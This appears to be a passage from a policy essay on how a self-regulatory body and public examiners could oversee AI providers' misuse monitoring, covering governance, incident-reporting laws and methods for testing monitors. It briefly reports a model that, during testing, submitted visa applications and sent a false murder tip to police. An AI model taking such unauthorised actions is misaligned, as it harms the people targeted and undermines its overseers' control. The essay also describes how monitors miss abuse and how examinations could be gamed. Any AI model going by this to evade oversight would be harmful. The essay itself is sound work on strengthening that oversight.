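A test before release can show that a model refuses to write malware, but not whether the provider will notice 50 accounts splitting that job six months later, or whether the monitor works on real traffic. Reflection AI's probe, for example, had a much higher false-positive rate on conversations from real deployment than on coding sessions.

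A body that supervised monitoring would also need different members. Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers companies that train large models, but FINRA's members are the firms that deal with customers. The closest equivalents in AI are the companies that receive API traffic, including cloud platforms, resellers and hosts of open-weight models. Thomas would make companies that deploy open-weight models follow the supervisor's rules without joining the SRO. For misuse monitoring, a better approach would be to set basic duties for everyone who sells API access and reserve regular examinations for those with the most traffic. If small hosts had no duties, abusers could move to them.

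### Would the industry control its own regulator?

Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favors the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labeled no firms at all.

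An AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) might have only a dozen members, and the largest would have far more influence than a typical broker has in a financial SRO. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Thomas replies that rivals want each other examined, because each rule costs some companies more than others, and that a supervisor can act if the SRO doesn't. The argument about rivals is weaker for monitoring than for model tests, because a company can try out a rival's new model but can't see whether the rival reviews its alerts. The members might also all prefer a lenient standard that saves them money.

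Thomas's main safeguard is therefore an independent majority on the board. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, an arrangement that grew out of a 1990s scandal. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided the odd eighths, so the gap between the buying and selling price of many shares was at least 25 cents instead of 12.5. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members, and reforms gave the public more say in its governance.

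Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to reverse that safeguard by approving a board with an industry majority. Whatever the SEC decides, the request shows that an SRO can try to remove a safeguard from its own rules once the scandal that prompted it has faded. A law creating an AI body should itself require an independent majority, so that only Congress could remove the requirement.

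### Limits on private rule-making

The Constitution restricts how much power Congress can give a private body, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that created an SRO for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the rules the SRO wrote. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a broker before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

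An AI body could therefore draft monitoring standards, but a government agency would have to approve them and be able to change them. The agency would probably also need to review any order to shut down a provider's service before the order took effect. Waiting for this review could be dangerous if the monitor had failed during an attack, so the agency would need a way to decide within hours. Agency approval also wouldn't avoid the limits on compulsory searches described in the previous section.

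Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examines these questions in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he says that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the companies' safeguards. That supports using private experts, but it also raises the question of how an agency without their expertise could supervise them.

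### Can an SRO replace a public regulator?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Financial history offers good support for this view. From 2004, the SEC supervised the largest investment banks under a program they could leave at any time. The SEC's chairman ended the program in September 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and said that voluntary regulation does not work.

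Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public regulator the advantages of an SRO, such as industry funding and freedom from civil service pay scales. He thinks Congress never would, because good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year. He also argues that an SRO's board would be safer from political pressure, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

These arguments are stronger for running technical tests than for deciding what the public should tolerate. Engineers can measure how often a monitor misses an attack, but deciding how many honest customers it may block to catch one more attacker is a political choice. A public agency should make that choice and be able to examine providers itself, even if an SRO does most of the routine work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, raised a related objection to Hassabis's plan, asking for a clear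 path from voluntary to compulsory rules and for independent audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that design choices will determine whether such a body is effective.

### Reporting the provider's own incidents

Some laws already require AI companies to report their own failures, which is different from referring a customer to the police.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
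|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
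| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | None stated |

The White House made its demand after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, also report that an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The first visa application dated from May, but Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The administration's AI task force called reporting "not optional" but didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

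A bipartisan US Senate bill would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Because the bill relies on the government's power as a customer, it would not cover companies that don't sell to the Pentagon. The UK has no general reporting duty of this kind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

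These rules only partly cover misuse by customers. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was below both limits, so OpenAI would not have had to report it as harm from such a risk. The EU's definition is wider because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to a single death. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's implementation of its law will influence AI governance elsewhere, so it matters how the state interprets such terms.

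Reporting requirements leave an even larger gap when a monitor breaks. A provider that discovers it has failed to check its cloud traffic since March may not have to report the failure unless it also knows of some resulting harm. US stock exchanges, by contrast, must notify the SEC immediately under Regulation SCI of significant failures in important systems, including those used for market surveillance, whether or not anyone exploited them. A similar rule for AI could require a report within 72 hours whenever a monitor has failed to check more than 1% of traffic for a day. The report would not need to mention any customer.

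### How an examiner could test a monitor

An examiner can start by planting invented cases of abuse. The examiner opens accounts that look like ordinary customers', sends requests through each route by which the provider receives traffic, and keeps a sealed list of what was sent and when. Some cases should consist of one obvious request, while others should split a task across several days or accounts. Afterwards, the examiner compares the list with the provider's alerts and its reviewers' decisions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

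| Route | Planted cases | Alerts | Correctly escalated by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| Cloud platform | 100 | 85 | 77 |
| Reseller | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| Zero-retention contract | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Overall recall is 64%, but that average doesn't show two separate faults. The monitor apparently isn't running on zero-retention traffic. It works on resellers' traffic, but reviewers dismiss half of those alerts, perhaps because they can't see who sent the requests. The examiner's 100 cases per route are far more than enough to detect a complete failure but too few to measure small differences, since 88 alerts are consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

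Planted cases show only whether the monitor catches the kinds of abuse the examiner thought of. A provider might also learn to recognize the examiner's accounts and treat them more strictly, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The examiner should therefore vary payment methods, writing styles and timing. It should also include harmless conversations to see how many the monitor flags. The provider would need to check with the examiner that a suspect is real before referring them to the police.

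The examiner's next step is to reread a sample of alerts. Suppose the provider's reviewers dismissed 40,000 alerts in a quarter, and the examiner rereads 400 of them at random and would have escalated eight. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests that reviewers wrongly dismissed about 800 alerts in the quarter, though with sampling error the true number could be between about 400 and 1,600. The examiner should also reread a sample of bans, because checking only dismissals would encourage the provider to ban too readily.

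Random samples of traffic that produced no alert are much less useful. In the earlier example, the monitor missed ten abusive sessions among nearly 10 million. An examiner who read 10,000 unflagged sessions would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of them. Examiners would do better to concentrate on sessions just below the threshold, as banks do in below-the-line testing.

Audit logs can reveal failures that no sample would. A useful log records how many sessions the monitor scored, which version was running, what the thresholds were, and who changed them. The examiner can compare sessions scored with sessions billed. If the provider billed customers for 300 million sessions in a month but scored only 291 million, the provider needs to explain the missing 9 million. Billing records are good for this comparison because a provider has a strong reason to count everything it can charge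 for. Comparing exchange records with surveillance data in a similar way could have exposed JPMorgan's gap years earlier.

Hashes can keep a provider from secretly rewriting its log after something goes wrong or before an examination. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the provider sends the latest hash to the examiner every evening. If someone later alters a threshold recorded in the log, the hashes after that entry no longer match the ones the examiner holds. This doesn't prove that the original entry was true.

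An examiner should first use planted cases and session counts, which reveal nothing about real customers. Rereading alerts exposes innocent people's conversations to another stranger. The examiner can reduce this intrusion by reading the alerts on the provider's premises, with names removed, and taking away only the results.

### Three ways to divide the work

| | Provider alone | Provider under examination | Direct state access |
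|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads customers' prompts | The provider | The provider, and an examiner for small samples | The provider and the state |
| Who can find a broken monitor | The provider | The provider or the examiner | The provider or the state |
| Abuse spread over several providers | Mostly missed | Found if providers share warnings | Easiest to find |
| Main danger | The provider neglects or hides failures | The examiner becomes too lenient | The state watches everyone |

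Leaving monitoring to the provider alone is fast and cheap, and for some kinds of misuse it may be enough. A provider whose model is being copied loses money, so it has good reason to look for copiers. Outside examination matters much more when misuse harms other people, as with hacking, fraud and weapons, because the provider bears only a small part of that harm.

Financial regulators such as the SEC and the FCA can search order data directly, so they don't have to rely on a broker to notice or report abuse. But prompts are far more private than orders, and a government database of everyone's prompts would be a tempting target for thieves and for officials who wanted to find critics. In the United States, the constitutional objections to compulsory searches would apply most strongly to such a database. The state would also need access to the model itself to run a probe like Reflection AI's.

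Examination lets an outsider check the provider's monitoring while the prompts stay with the provider, and it is affordable. If an examiner reread 400 alerts a quarter at each of 12 providers, spending ten minutes on each alert, the work would take 3,200 hours a year, or about two full-time reviewers. Planting convincing cases requires more expensive people, but even 50 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 4% of FINRA's budget.

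The examiner must not depend on the companies it examines. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hope to keep the contract. A public supervisor could assign auditors instead, repeat some of their tests, and publish each provider's results without revealing its thresholds. Even without a new law, the six companies could let the auditors due by December 31 plant cases and compare session counts.
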